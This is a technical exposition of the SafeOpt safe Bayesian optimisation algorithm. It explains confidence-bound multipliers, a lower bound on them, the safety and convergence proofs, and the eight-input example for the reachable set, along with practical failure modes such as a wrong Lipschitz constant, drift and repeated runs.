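The term $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$ still widens the bars, and for rough functions it can grow like a power of the number of tests. When all the inputs are fixed in advance, many kernels allow much narrower bars, whose width grows only logarithmically. In 2021 Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi posed the open problem of whether bars this narrow are also possible when the inputs depend on earlier measurements. Lattimore partly answered it in 2023 by proving that the $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$ is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem.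 But the proof concerns a quantity that is not the function's value at any input, and it uses a domain that grows with the number of measurements.

In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved that the term cannot be removed for every kernel in the original setting, with separate rounds and a fixed domain. Their proof uses a sequence of tests designed to make the Gaussian process's predictions badly wrong.

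An input in the example has two coordinates, $a$ between −1 and 1 and $b$ on a circle. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in $a$ and a fairly rough periodic kernel in $b$, and the true function is $f(a,b)=-Ba$. The values of $b$ follow a fixed schedule that visits the same equally spaced points 20 times. The test designer knows $f$ and can therefore subtract it from the measurements to recover the noise, then set each new $a$ to a weighted sum of the earlier noise terms. This deliberately correlates $a$ with the noise, and part of this correlation appears in the fitted model as a slope in $a$.

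For a large enough number $n$ of tests, they show that with probability at least 6/11 the error at the point $(1,0)$ is at least

$$c\,\Big(B+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\gamma_n}\Big)$$

posterior standard deviations, where $c$ depends only on the smoothness of the periodic kernel. Up to a constant factor, this matches the width that the self-normalised argument provides. In one version of the example the necessary width grows like $n^{1/4}$, so it doubles when the number of tests rises sixteenfold. Bars that adjust their width to the data do not escape either: if they are to cover the function with probability $1-\delta$ in this example, they have to be this wide with probability at least $6/11-\delta$.

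The result leaves open several ways to get narrower bars. It uses a specially built kernel, and nobody knows yet whether the Matérn or squared exponential kernels, which most SafeOpt users choose, behave as badly on their own. It also applies only to error bars centred on the posterior mean. And SafeOpt does not use knowledge of $f$ to choose tests that mislead the model. Narrower bars may well cover the function in nearly all real runs of SafeOpt.

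However, a proof of that would have to use special properties of the kernel or of SafeOpt's selection rule. The multipliers in the frequentist bounds above are valid for *any* rule that picks inputs from past measurements, and the new lower bound means that no argument this general can avoid $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$ for all kernels. Another option is to change how the algorithm collects data. Several optimisation algorithms without safety constraints choose each batch of inputs before seeing any of its results, so that the narrower bounds for fixed inputs apply within the batch. A safe algorithm could in principle do the same inside its current safe set.

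Error bars that are somewhat too narrow usually just make an ordinary optimiser waste a few tests. SafeOpt uses the lower end of the bar to decide whether an input is safe, so a bar that is too narrow can lead it to test an unsafe input. With the numbers used above, a multiplier of 3 would let SafeOpt certify an input to within 0.1 after 9 tests instead of 41, and many implementations use a small constant like this. But no frequentist theorem in this line of work supports a constant multiplier for all inputs and all rounds.

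## What the safety half of the theorem says and what it leaves out

Safety follows from a short deterministic argument if the coverage event occurs, $L$ is a true Lipschitz constant of $f$, and every seed is safe.

The proof goes by induction over the rounds. The inputs in $S_0$ are safe by assumption. Suppose that everything in $S_{t-1}$ is safe, and take any input $x'$ in $S_t$. It can only have entered because some $x$ in $S_{t-1}$ satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. Therefore

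$$f(x') \;\ge\; f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h .$$

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second is coverage, and the third is the rule for entering the safe set. Since the algorithm only tests inputs in $S_t$, every test is safe.

Berkenkamp and colleagues present the proof as an induction, but the chain of inequalities requires only that the lower bound at $x$ is true, not that $x$ is safe. The seeds have to be safe because the algorithm starts their lower bounds at $h$. If a seed's true value is below $h$, that bound is false from the start, but it still certifies the seed as safe in every round.

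The safety proof covers every input in the safe set, including the one the algorithm recommends. It doesn't depend on the rule for choosing tests, so an engineer can test a different certified input, or stop at any time, without weakening the safety guarantee. The frequentist multipliers hold for any choice based on past measurements. Only the optimality guarantee requires the algorithm to test the candidate with the widest error bar.

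### One event for the whole run

In the appendix by Berkenkamp and colleagues, many lemmas hold "with probability at least $1-\delta$". These lemmas all refer to the same coverage event, so their failure probabilities do not add up. The probability that any of them fails is at most $\delta$, however many tests the run contains.

The probability of an unsafe test can be well below $\delta$, because coverage can fail without causing an unsafe test. If $f$ lies above the upper end of a bar, the algorithm may misjudge which input is best, but this error will not make it certify an unsafe one. A bar that is wrong far from the safe set may also have no effect on safety.

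A guarantee for each round separately is much weaker than one for the whole run. If every round carries a 5% risk of a violation and the rounds are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 100 rounds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If the 5% risk covers the whole run, that probability is at most 5%, even after 10,000 rounds.

Real rounds are not independent, because successive error bars share most of their data. Suppose an engineer tests one input 100 times under normally distributed noise and, after each test, draws a bar extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the average so far. Each bar has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and the chance that at least one misses is about 37%, far below the 99.4% for independent bars. That chance still rises towards 100% as the tests continue.

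A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that is valid in all rounds at once. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show that such intervals are valid at whatever round the experimenter stops, even if they choose that round with hindsight. For a single average, the paper's best intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a 100,000-fold range in the number of measurements.

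The simplest way to extend a guarantee from single rounds to a whole run is a union bound. Round $t$ gets a share $\delta_t = 6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ of the total failure probability $\delta$, as in the Bayesian multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues. With $\delta = 5\%$, the first round gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the same shares so that experimenters can check their results after 100, 500 or 1,000 measurements and stop when they like.

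The self-normalised bound does not need these shares. It gave a multiplier of 6.4 in the earlier example with $\gamma=10$ and $\lambda=0.01$. If the same bound held only one round at a time, a user would have to replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(1/\delta_t)$. The multiplier would then be 8.0 in round 100 and 9.2 in round 10,000, even with the information gain held fixed. The union bound would still give a valid guarantee, but the larger multiplier would make the algorithm explore more slowly.

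### Guarantees that sound similar

SafeOpt is meant for problems where a single violation is a failure, so the appropriate guarantee is one that covers the whole run. Some algorithms in the SafeOpt family offer a different guarantee.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) builds error bars from random functions drawn from a model of $f$. Its safety theorem applies to each iteration separately. With the settings used in the experiments, it guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the next test is safe with probability at least 90%. The method tuned a real Furuta pendulum for 20 iterations without a violation. If each iteration had carried an independent 10% risk, all 20 would have been safe only 12% of the time. The actual risk was probably lower, although a single run is weak evidence. To guarantee that all 20 iterations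 are safe with probability at least 90%, a union bound would require a risk of about 0.5% in each. By contrast, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves safety for all rounds until the algorithm stops, jointly with optimality.

A constant confidence multiplier also gives a weaker guarantee, which Berkenkamp and colleagues describe as roughly a limit on the failure probability per iteration.

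The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) aims for a chosen violation rate $\alpha$. It determines the multiplier from a running correction, which rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after an unsafe test and falls by $\eta\alpha$ after a safe one, where $\eta$ is a step size. These changes balance out when a share $\alpha$ of the tests is unsafe, so $\alpha=5\%$ means about five violations in 100 tests. This may be acceptable if a violation is only unpleasant, but not if one violation destroys the drone.

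### What happens in the remaining runs

The theorem does not limit the number or size of violations if coverage fails. With $\delta=1\%$, it allows a system in which 99 out of 100 runs have no violations and nearly every test in the remaining run is unsafe.

If the lower bound at $x$ is too high by $e$, the inequalities in the safety proof only give $f(x') \ge h - e$. The Lipschitz condition therefore still limits the depth of a violation to $e$, but the theorem does not bound $e$. If the norm bound $B$ is correct and the kernel is scaled to 1, $f$ never falls below $-B$, but for a drone the values above $-B$ may well include a crash.

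The algorithm does not correct such an error by itself, because its lower bounds never fall. It may test an unsafe input again even after a very bad reading there.

The risk $\delta$ also leaves out the possibility that the assumptions are false. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with norm 10 and set $\delta$ to 0.01. With the correct norm in the multiplier, no run had a violation. When they entered a norm of 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs did, about 13 times as many as $\delta$ would allow. They got the same $1-\delta$ on paper in both cases. (They also show that a hard bound on the noise can give a safety guarantee with no $\delta$ at all, though that requires assumptions of its own.)

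### The average trial and the actual trial

The theorem's safety guarantee applies to $f(x)$, and whether that is enough depends on the source of the noise. If the noise comes from a poor sensor, a reading below the threshold $h$ can be a false alarm. But in the first drone experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the noise term mostly represented differences in the drone's starting position, which affect how the drone actually flies. In such a case, $f(x)$ is an average over flights, so a single flight can fall below the threshold even at a setting that counts as safe. If $f(x)=h$ exactly and the noise is symmetric, about half of the flights would fall below it.

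The margin can be small compared with the noise. For the limit on angular velocity, Berkenkamp and colleagues expected typical settings to have a margin of less than 0.1 radians per second, and they set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1 too. Under that model, a safe setting with a true margin of 0.05 would give a reading over the limit in about 31% of trials.

A user who wants to protect every trial has to raise the threshold. If the noise never exceeds some bound, adding that bound to $h$ is enough. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, raising $h$ by 0.37 leaves at most about a 1% chance that any of 100 readings falls below the original threshold, provided coverage holds.

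### Many runs

The failure probability $\delta$ applies to a single run. A company that tunes 100 drones, each in its own run with $\delta=1\%$, faces a risk of up to 63% that at least one run fails, if the noise is independent between runs. Restarting from scratch on the same drone counts as another run.

Fixing this requires only a fairly small increase in the multiplier, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. If the company sets $\delta=0.01\%$ for each drone, the risk over all 100 is at most 1%. In the running example, the multiplier rises from 6.4 to 7.2.

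### Systems that change

Sui and colleagues restrict SafeOpt to problems in which one test does not change the system for the next. A hard landing that bends a rotor violates this condition, and so does a treatment whose effects carry over to the next session. The theorem also does not model time within a trial. If a drone must stay below some speed at every moment, the user has to build that limit into the function, for example by measuring the highest speed during the flight.

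Slow drift is harder to notice. The safe set relies on lower bounds that may no longer be true if the system has worn since the algorithm computed them, and running more tests does not remove those bounds.

Sometimes the error bars themselves show that coverage has failed. If the bar at an input runs from 1.20 to 1.80 in one round and from 0.60 to 1.10 in a later one, no value lies in both, so at least one of the bars missed $f$. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that, for a valid confidence sequence, the probability of ever getting an empty intersection is below the failure probability. So if a user has set $\delta$ to 1% and an intersection is empty, it is reasonable to suspect the assumptions before bad luck. Howard and colleagues consider drift a particularly likely cause.

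A non-empty intersection of confidence intervals does not prove that they contain the true value. Intervals from 1.20 to 1.80 and from 1.15 to 1.60 overlap, but the true value may be 0.90. Because the intervals share data, one misleading measurement can shift many of them in the same direction.

SafeOpt's pseudocode has no instruction for an empty intersection. An implementation that stores only the highest lower end and the lowest upper end would get a negative width. The algorithm would avoid testing that input, because it picks the widest bar, but it could still use the false lower bound to certify the neighbours. A careful implementation should check for empty intersections at all inputs, including uncertified ones, and stop if it finds one. Howard and colleagues describe an online testing platform that instead discards its data and starts again. With SafeOpt, that would mean going back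 to the seed set, and after a drift the seeds may be unsafe too.

### Several constraints and changing conditions

With several constraints, the safety proof applies the same inequalities to each one. Because SafeOpt-MC treats the performance function and the constraints as one joint function, a single coverage event covers them all, and the user does not have to divide $\delta$ among them. The multiplier is larger instead, because the joint function has a larger norm bound and a larger information gain.

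A joint model avoids dividing $\delta$ among the functions, but it can need a larger multiplier. For five unrelated functions, each with norm 1 and an information gain of 10, and with the other numbers from the running example, the joint multiplier in the self-normalised form is about 12.7. Five separate models with a failure probability of $\delta/5$ each would need only 6.7. The joint model is more attractive if the functions are related and the kernel reflects this, because a measurement of one then helps to predict the others. The joint model's analysis leaves out correlated noise, such as a gust of wind that disturbs position and angular velocity together. Separate models can handle such noise, since a union bound doesn't require independent failures.

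Berkenkamp and colleagues extend the theorem to contexts, which are conditions that affect the system but that the algorithm does not choose, such as battery level or weather. They include the context in the kernel and take the information gain over all contexts, so the error bars hold for all contexts jointly. Running a separate copy of SafeOpt for each context would give each copy its own $\delta$. The extension can also handle drift if the user can measure what is drifting and enter it as a context.

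But the extension assumes that the algorithm already has at least one certified input for whatever context comes up. Without that assumption, an adversary could pick a context about which the algorithm knows nothing. In the paper's drone experiment, the context was the speed at which the drone flew in a circle, and the team raised it from 1 to 1.8 metres per second by setting it to the highest speed for which they had safe parameters. When users can't control the context, as with weather, they need safe seeds for every context in advance, or they have to stop and ask an expert when the safe set is empty, which only helps if stopping is itself safe.

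## The best value that safe expansion can reach

An algorithm that tests only its seeds is safe, but it may never find a better setting than the one it started from. The theorem's optimality guarantee therefore compares the recommendation with the $\epsilon$-reachable maximum $f^*_\epsilon$. A small change in $\epsilon$, $L$ or the seed set can change this benchmark substantially.

### The reachability operator

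Suppose an engineer knew $f$ to within $\epsilon$ at every input in a set $S$. At an input $x'$ in that set they could count on a value of $f(x')-\epsilon$, and the Lipschitz constant would tell them how far from $x'$ the function must stay above the threshold. Sui and colleagues turn this into the one-step reachability operator:

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{\,x \in D : f(x')-\epsilon-L\,d(x',x) \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in S\,\}.$$

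The engineer could then learn $f$ at the new inputs and take another step from there. Applying the operator $n$ times gives $R^n_\epsilon(S_0)$. On a finite set $D$ the growth must stop at some point, and the set that remains is the $\epsilon$-reachable set. Its highest value is the benchmark:

$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0) = \lim_{n\to\infty} R^n_\epsilon(S_0), \qquad f^*_\epsilon = \max_{x\in\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)} f(x).$$

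SafeOpt extends its safe set by almost the same rule as the operator, but it uses the lower bound $\ell_t(x')$, computed from measurements, where the operator uses the true value of $f$. Since $f$ is unknown, a user cannot compute the reachable set, and even after a successful run does not know what the benchmark was.

When $f$ is also the safety function, its global maximum is always safe, because it is at least as high as the value at any seed. But the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will find it, because confirming that the maximum is safe might require testing inputs that the algorithm cannot certify as safe.

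### Eight inputs on a line

In this example, the inputs are 0, 0.1, …, 0.7, the threshold is $h=0$, the Lipschitz constant is $L=5$, and input 0 is the only seed. An input $x'$ can certify as safe every input within a distance of $(f(x')-\epsilon-h)/L$, labelled "reach" in the table. Neighbouring inputs are 0.1 apart, so an input needs a reach of at least 0.1 to certify the next one.

| Input | $f$ | Reach, $\epsilon=0$ | Joins, $\epsilon=0$ | Reach, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Joins, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
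|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | seed | 0.14 | seed |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.13 | step 1 | 0.11 | step 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.11 | step 2 | 0.09 | step 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.18 | step 3 | 0.16 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.11 | step 4 | 0.09 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | step 5 | 0.02 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.12 | never | 0.10 | never |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.20 | never | 0.18 | never |

With $\epsilon=0$, expansion stops at input 0.5, because the value there, 0.20, guarantees safety only for inputs within 0.04. The benchmark is the best value along the way, which is 0.9 at input 0.3. With $\epsilon=0.1$, expansion stops at input 0.2, where the guarantee falls just short of the next input, and the benchmark drops to 0.8, the value at the seed.

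Every input in the example is safe, and the best is 0.7, where the function's value is 1.0. Safe expansion cannot reach it with any correct Lipschitz constant $L$. The function changes by as much as 0.4 between neighbouring inputs, so $L$ must be at least 4, but none of the first six inputs can be used to show that 0.6 is safe unless $L$ is 3 or less.

The change between the two benchmarks happens at $\epsilon=0.05$. Input 0.2 certifies input 0.3 if $0.55-\epsilon-0.5\ge0$, which holds up to and including $\epsilon=0.05$. Input 0.4 has the same value as input 0.2, so it certifies input 0.5 under the same condition.

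### How the promise jumps

The accuracy $\epsilon$ enters the guarantee twice. It first determines the benchmark, and then the theorem subtracts it from the benchmark:

| $\epsilon$ | Reachable inputs | Benchmark $f^*_\epsilon$ | Guaranteed value $f^*_\epsilon-\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 0.06 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
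| 0.01 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

All five rows apply to the same run, and the lower ones take effect after more tests. An algorithm could meet the guarantees in the first three rows just by recommending the seed. Here, a recommendation within 0.1 of the benchmark can be 0.3 below the best safe value.

Berkenkamp and colleagues describe learning the constraints to accuracy $\epsilon$ as equivalent to requiring a minimum slack of $\epsilon$. If $L$ is correct, every reachable input other than the seeds does have a value of at least $h+\epsilon$. A learner with a coarse $\epsilon$ therefore cannot cross a narrow passage where values are just above the threshold, however good the region beyond it is.

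Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested SafeOpt on a one-dimensional function whose safe optimum lay beyond a stretch where the function came very close to the threshold, so an algorithm had to learn the values there to within a very small error. SafeOpt took longer to get past the stretch when its Lipschitz constant was too low or too high.

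A step of length $d$ from $x'$ is possible if $f(x')-h\ge\epsilon+L\,d$, so a larger Lipschitz constant $L$, like a larger $\epsilon$, increases the margin $f(x')-h$ that the step requires. In the example, raising $L$ from 5 to 6 stops expansion at input 0.2 even with $\epsilon=0$. The algorithm stays safe, but the benchmark drops from 0.9 to 0.8. With $L=4$, the smallest correct value, the benchmark remains 0.9 for any $\epsilon$ up to 0.15.

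Setting $L$ too low can raise the benchmark, but it can also lead SafeOpt to test an unsafe input. With $L=2.5$ and $\epsilon=0$, all eight inputs become reachable and the benchmark rises to 1.0. Now suppose that the function has the same values up to input 0.5 but falls to −0.2 at input 0.6, which is therefore unsafe. SafeOpt still certifies input 0.6 from the value at input 0.3, because $0.9-2.5\times0.3=0.15$, and may then test it. This could happen after SafeOpt has tested only inputs 0 and 0.3, whose values differ by just 0.1 and so don't show that $L$ is too low. Tests at the inputs in between would show it, since the values at 0.2 and 0.3 differ by 0.35 and $L=2.5$ allows only 0.25, but SafeOpt does not check $L$ against its measurements.

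*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes that the norm bound $B$ also implies a Lipschitz constant. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces $L\,d(x,x')$ in the reachability operator with the norm times $\sqrt{2(k(x,x)-k(x,x'))}$. The accuracy still affects both the reachable set and the final gap.

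This can make the steps shorter than necessary. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that even the true norm may be too conservative, because a function is likely to be roughest in unsafe regions, where the algorithm never goes. Its method therefore also uses norms on smaller parts of the domain. The eight-point example has a similar problem, although its rough part is safe. The slope of 4 occurs only beyond input 0.5, and the steepest slope among the reachable inputs is 3.5.

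The benchmark depends on the seed set. If the engineer starts from input 0.7 instead of input 0, the benchmark is 1.0 from the first round. If they start from input 0.3 with $\epsilon=0.1$, the reachable set consists of inputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the benchmark is 0.9. Expansion can go from 0.3 to 0.2, but at this accuracy it cannot go from 0.2 to 0.3, because the lower value at 0.2 is not enough to certify 0.3 as safe.

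Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that adding a safe seed never shrinks the reachable set, so it never lowers the benchmark. An engineer who can find one more safe setting in a different part of the range, perhaps from a simulation, may gain more from adding it than from testing for longer.

The benchmark also depends on the grid of inputs $D$. Suppose that $f$ follows straight lines between the eight inputs and the engineer spaces the inputs 0.02 apart instead of 0.1. Each step then needs a margin of only 0.1 above $\epsilon$. Since $f$ never falls below 0.2, every input is reachable for any $\epsilon$ up to 0.1, and the benchmark is 1.0. On the coarse grid, input 0.7 was unreachable because the steps were too long. A finer grid does not help if $f$ falls below $h+\epsilon$ everywhere along some barrier between the seed and the optimum. A finer grid also puts more inputs into $\bar R_0(S_0)$,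 whose size appears in the theorem's formula for the number of tests.

**Separate constraints.** In SafeOpt-MC, only the constraints determine the reachable set:

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S\cup\bigcap_{i=1}^{q}\{\,x\in D : g_i(x')-\epsilon-L\,d(x',x)\ge0\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\,\}.$$

A dip in performance then does not stop the safe set from expanding. If the eight values above measured only performance, and a single constraint had the value 0.8 everywhere, the whole line would be reachable for any $\epsilon$ up to 0.3.

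The same $\epsilon$ applies to every function, whatever its units. With $\epsilon=0.1$, if a drone setting keeps angular velocity within its limit by less than 0.1 radians per second, the algorithm could not use that setting to certify any other as safe, even if an error of 0.1 in the performance score would be harmless. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data when the functions have different scales.

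### Could another algorithm do better?

Sui and colleagues write that no algorithm able to learn $f$ only up to $\epsilon$ could certify an input outside $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues likewise call this set the best one can do without violating the constraints. Whether these claims are correct depends on the information available to the algorithm.

Take a learner that knows $L$ but nothing else about the shape of $f$. At the inputs it has certified, it cannot rule out that $f$ is $\epsilon$ lower than it really is. Now consider the function

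$$g(x)=\max_{x'\in\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)}\big[f(x')-\epsilon-L\,d(x',x)\big].$$

The function $g$ never changes faster than the rate $L$. If $L$ is correct for $f$, $g$ equals $f-\epsilon$ throughout the reachable set and is below $h$ everywhere else. If a seed lies within $\epsilon$ of the threshold, $g$ needs a small adjustment to keep that seed safe. In the example with $\epsilon=0.1$, $g$ equals 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45 at the first three inputs and −0.05 at input 0.3.

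The learner cannot tell $f$ from $g$, and testing input 0.3 would be unsafe if $g$ were the true function. The claim is correct for this learner, and choosing tests differently would not help.

A real run can certify inputs outside $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. Suppose that $\epsilon=0.1$ and the error bar at input 0.2 runs from 0.51 to 0.61. The bar is 0.1 wide, but its lower end is only 0.04 below the true value of 0.55, which is enough to certify input 0.3, outside the reachable set for $\epsilon=0.1$. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that SafeOpt cannot go beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$ as long as the coverage event holds. In the example, it then never certifies input 0.6, however many tests it makes. The convergence proof shows that the algorithm eventually covers $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, so this set is the minimum it reaches and $\bar R_0(S_0)$ is the maximum.

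A learner that uses the kernel can go past even that maximum. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the safety threshold is $h=0$, and the seed is input 0. The kernel is squared exponential with lengthscale 1, and the user knows that the norm of $f$ is at most 1, which implies $L=1$. The true function is $f(x)=0.5\,k(x,0)$, which is about 0.50, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.24 at the four inputs. Even with exact measurements, Lipschitz steps stop at input 0.8, because the value there guarantees only that $f(1.2)$ is at least about $0.36-0.4=-0.04$, which is below $h$.

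The Gaussian process uses all three measurements together. With exact measurements, a multiplier of $B=1$ gives valid error bars. At input 1.2 the posterior mean is 0.243 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.124, so the lower end of the error bar is about 0.12. The fourth input must therefore be safe, although it is not in $\bar R_0(S_0)$. A function with such a small norm cannot pass through these three values, which lie on a gentle curve, and then fall below zero at the next input. The Lipschitz rule cannot establish this because it uses only one certified input at a time.

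In their 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues describe a modified rule that uses this knowledge by also certifying an input if its own lower bound is above $h$. They report that a version of the theorem still holds, with $|D|$ in place of $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$ in the formula for the number of tests. The larger number makes sense because the modified algorithm can certify inputs outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$, so that set's size no longer limits how often the safe set can grow. The claim that no algorithm could do better therefore applies only to learners that generalise by Lipschitz steps alone. Bottero and colleagues define a different reachable set for learners that rely on the Gaussian process.

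Neither kind of learner is guaranteed to reach a safe region that unsafe inputs separate from the seeds. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) found two separate safe regions among the controller settings of a real Furuta pendulum, and the region that SafeOpt could not reach contained a slightly better controller. Their algorithm seeks the global optimum by switching to a backup controller when a trial approaches danger. This requires that the user can monitor and interrupt each trial, and that the best controller keeps the system within the region from which the backup controllers can recover.

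## Why the algorithm gets there

If the coverage event occurs, SafeOpt's recommendation eventually comes within $\epsilon$ of the $\epsilon$-reachable maximum. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove this through a series of short lemmas that extend the original proof by Sui and colleagues to several constraints. Apart from the coverage event, the argument is deterministic, and with a single safety function it needs only simple inequalities.

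Sui and colleagues divide a run into stages, stretches of rounds during which the safe set stays the same. They prove that a stage cannot last long unless the safe set already contains the whole $\epsilon$-reachable set, and that a run has only a limited number of stages.

### The safe set never shrinks

A newly computed error bar $Q_t(x)$ can be wider than the previous one because the multiplier $b_t$ rises, even though the posterior standard deviation never does. If $b_t$ goes from 4.0 to 4.2 while the standard deviation at $x$ stays at 0.5, the bar's full width grows from 4.0 to 4.2. The bar's centre can also move down after a low measurement. An algorithm that used only the newest bars could therefore withdraw a safety certificate it had already given.

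SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that the resulting interval cannot grow, even if the uncertainty later increases.

By induction, the safe set therefore never loses an input. Suppose $x$ entered $S_t$ because some input $z$ in $S_{t-1}$ satisfied $\ell_t(z)-L\,d(z,x)\ge h$. In the next round, $z$ is still in the safe set and its lower bound is at least as high, so the inequality still holds and $x$ stays in the set. Each seed also stays, because its lower bound starts at $h$ and its distance to itself is zero.

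### The widest error bar has to shrink

During a stage, the candidate set $G_t\cup M_t$ can only shrink. An input is an expander if its upper bound is high enough that some uncertified input could be certified as safe, and upper bounds can only fall while the set of uncertified inputs stays the same. An input is a potential maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, which can only rise.

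As a result, the tested bar never gets wider from one round to the next within a stage. The input that SafeOpt tests now was already a candidate in the previous round, and its bar was at least as wide then. SafeOpt tested the candidate with the widest bar in that round, so that bar was at least as wide as the one it tests now.

How fast does the width shrink? The answer comes from the information gain. A bar is at most $2b_t$ posterior standard deviations wide. A test at an input with posterior variance $s^2$ yields $\tfrac12\ln(1+s^2/\sigma^2)$ nats of information, so testing a wide bar always yields a lot of information. With the kernel scaled so that $s^2\le1$,

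$$s^2 \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1+s^2/\sigma^2)}{\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)} .$$

Adding this up over all tests made so far gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j(x_j)^2 \;\le\; 4b_t^2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\sigma_{j-1}^2(x_j) \;\le\; C_1\,b_t^2\,\gamma_t, \qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})} .$$

The constant 8 is the product of 4, which comes from squaring the width, and 2, which cancels the ½ in the information gain. The first inequality also requires a multiplier that never decreases, so that $b_t$ can replace all the earlier multipliers as an upper bound.

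If the current stage has lasted $n$ rounds, the latest width is the smallest of the $n$ widths in that stage, so $n$ times its square is at most the sum:

$$w_t(x_t) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C_1\,b_t^2\,\gamma_t}{n}} .$$

Since $x_t$ has the widest bar, every candidate satisfies this bound. Halving the width takes about four times as many rounds, or somewhat more because $b_t$ and $\gamma_t$ also grow. With several constraints, a candidate's width is that of its widest bar across all the functions, and the information gain counts all the measurements.

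### Narrow error bars force the safe set to grow

Now suppose that every candidate's bar is at most $\epsilon$ wide, but some input in the $\epsilon$-reachable set is still uncertified. Then a single reachability step from the current safe set must lead to a new input. (If it did not, further steps would not either, and the safe set would already contain everything reachable from the seeds.) So there are an uncertified input $x$ and a certified input $z$ with

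$$f(z)-\epsilon-L\,d(z,x)\ge h .$$

The input $z$ must be an expander. Its upper bound is at least $f(z)$, so $u_t(z)-L\,d(z,x)$ is at least $h$, which is the definition of an expander. As a candidate, $z$ has a bar no wider than $\epsilon$, and its lower end is at least $f(z)-\epsilon$. Therefore

$$\ell_t(z)-L\,d(z,x)\;\ge\; f(z)-\epsilon-L\,d(z,x)\;\ge\; h .$$

This is the line where the proof needs the Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is the quantity SafeOpt checks before certifying $x$, so learning $f$ accurately at $z$ is enough to certify $x$, which the algorithm has never tested. If $z$ had already been in the safe set in the previous round, $x$ would have joined in this one, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is uncertified. If $z$ has only just joined, $x$ joins in the next round. Either way, the safe set cannot stay the same.

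The definitions of the reachable set and of an expander use the same term $L\,d(z,x)$ as the certification rule, so only the safety half of the theorem needs $L$ to be correct. Without a Lipschitz rule, $x$ could be certified only if its own error bar were high enough, and narrow bars at the candidates do not guarantee that.

The line of eight inputs from the last section illustrates this step, with $h=0$, $L=5$ and neighbouring inputs 0.1 apart. Suppose SafeOpt has certified inputs 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and every candidate's bar is at most 0.05 wide. The value at input 0.2 is 0.55, so the upper end of its bar is at least 0.55. That exceeds the 0.50 needed to certify input 0.3, so 0.2 is an expander and therefore a candidate. The lower end of its bar is then at least 0.50, which is just enough to certify input 0.3. With bars 0.06 wide, the lower end could be 0.49 and expansion could stop there,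 which matches the jump in the benchmark at $\epsilon=0.05$.

### The recommended input is good enough

Once the safe set contains the whole $\epsilon$-reachable set and every candidate's bar is at most $\epsilon$ wide, the recommendation meets the guarantee. Let $x^*$ be the best input in the safe set. Its upper bound is at least $f(x^*)$, which no correct lower bound in the safe set can exceed, so $x^*$ is a potential maximiser and its bar is at most $\epsilon$ wide. SafeOpt recommends the input $\hat x_t$ with the highest lower bound, so

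$$f(\hat x_t)\;\ge\;\ell_t(\hat x_t)\;\ge\;\ell_t(x^*)\;\ge\;f(x^*)-\epsilon\;\ge\;f^*_\epsilon-\epsilon .$$

The last inequality holds because the best value in the safe set is at least as high as the best value in the smaller reachable set. The guarantee still holds after further testing because later rounds may change the recommendation but never reduce the highest lower bound.

(The printed proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues contains a few slips. Lemma 7 should claim that the safe set strictly grows, since otherwise it claims nothing new. Lemma 8 writes the tested input where it means the recommended one. $N_n$ and $T_n$ are the same quantity, and the sums of squared widths in Lemma 5 should contain $\beta$ instead of $\beta^{1/2}$.)

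### Counting the rounds

A stage within the first $t^*$ rounds needs at most about

$$T=\frac{C_1\,b_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds to bring all candidate bars down to $\epsilon$. After that, the safe set grows or already covers the $\epsilon$-reachable set.

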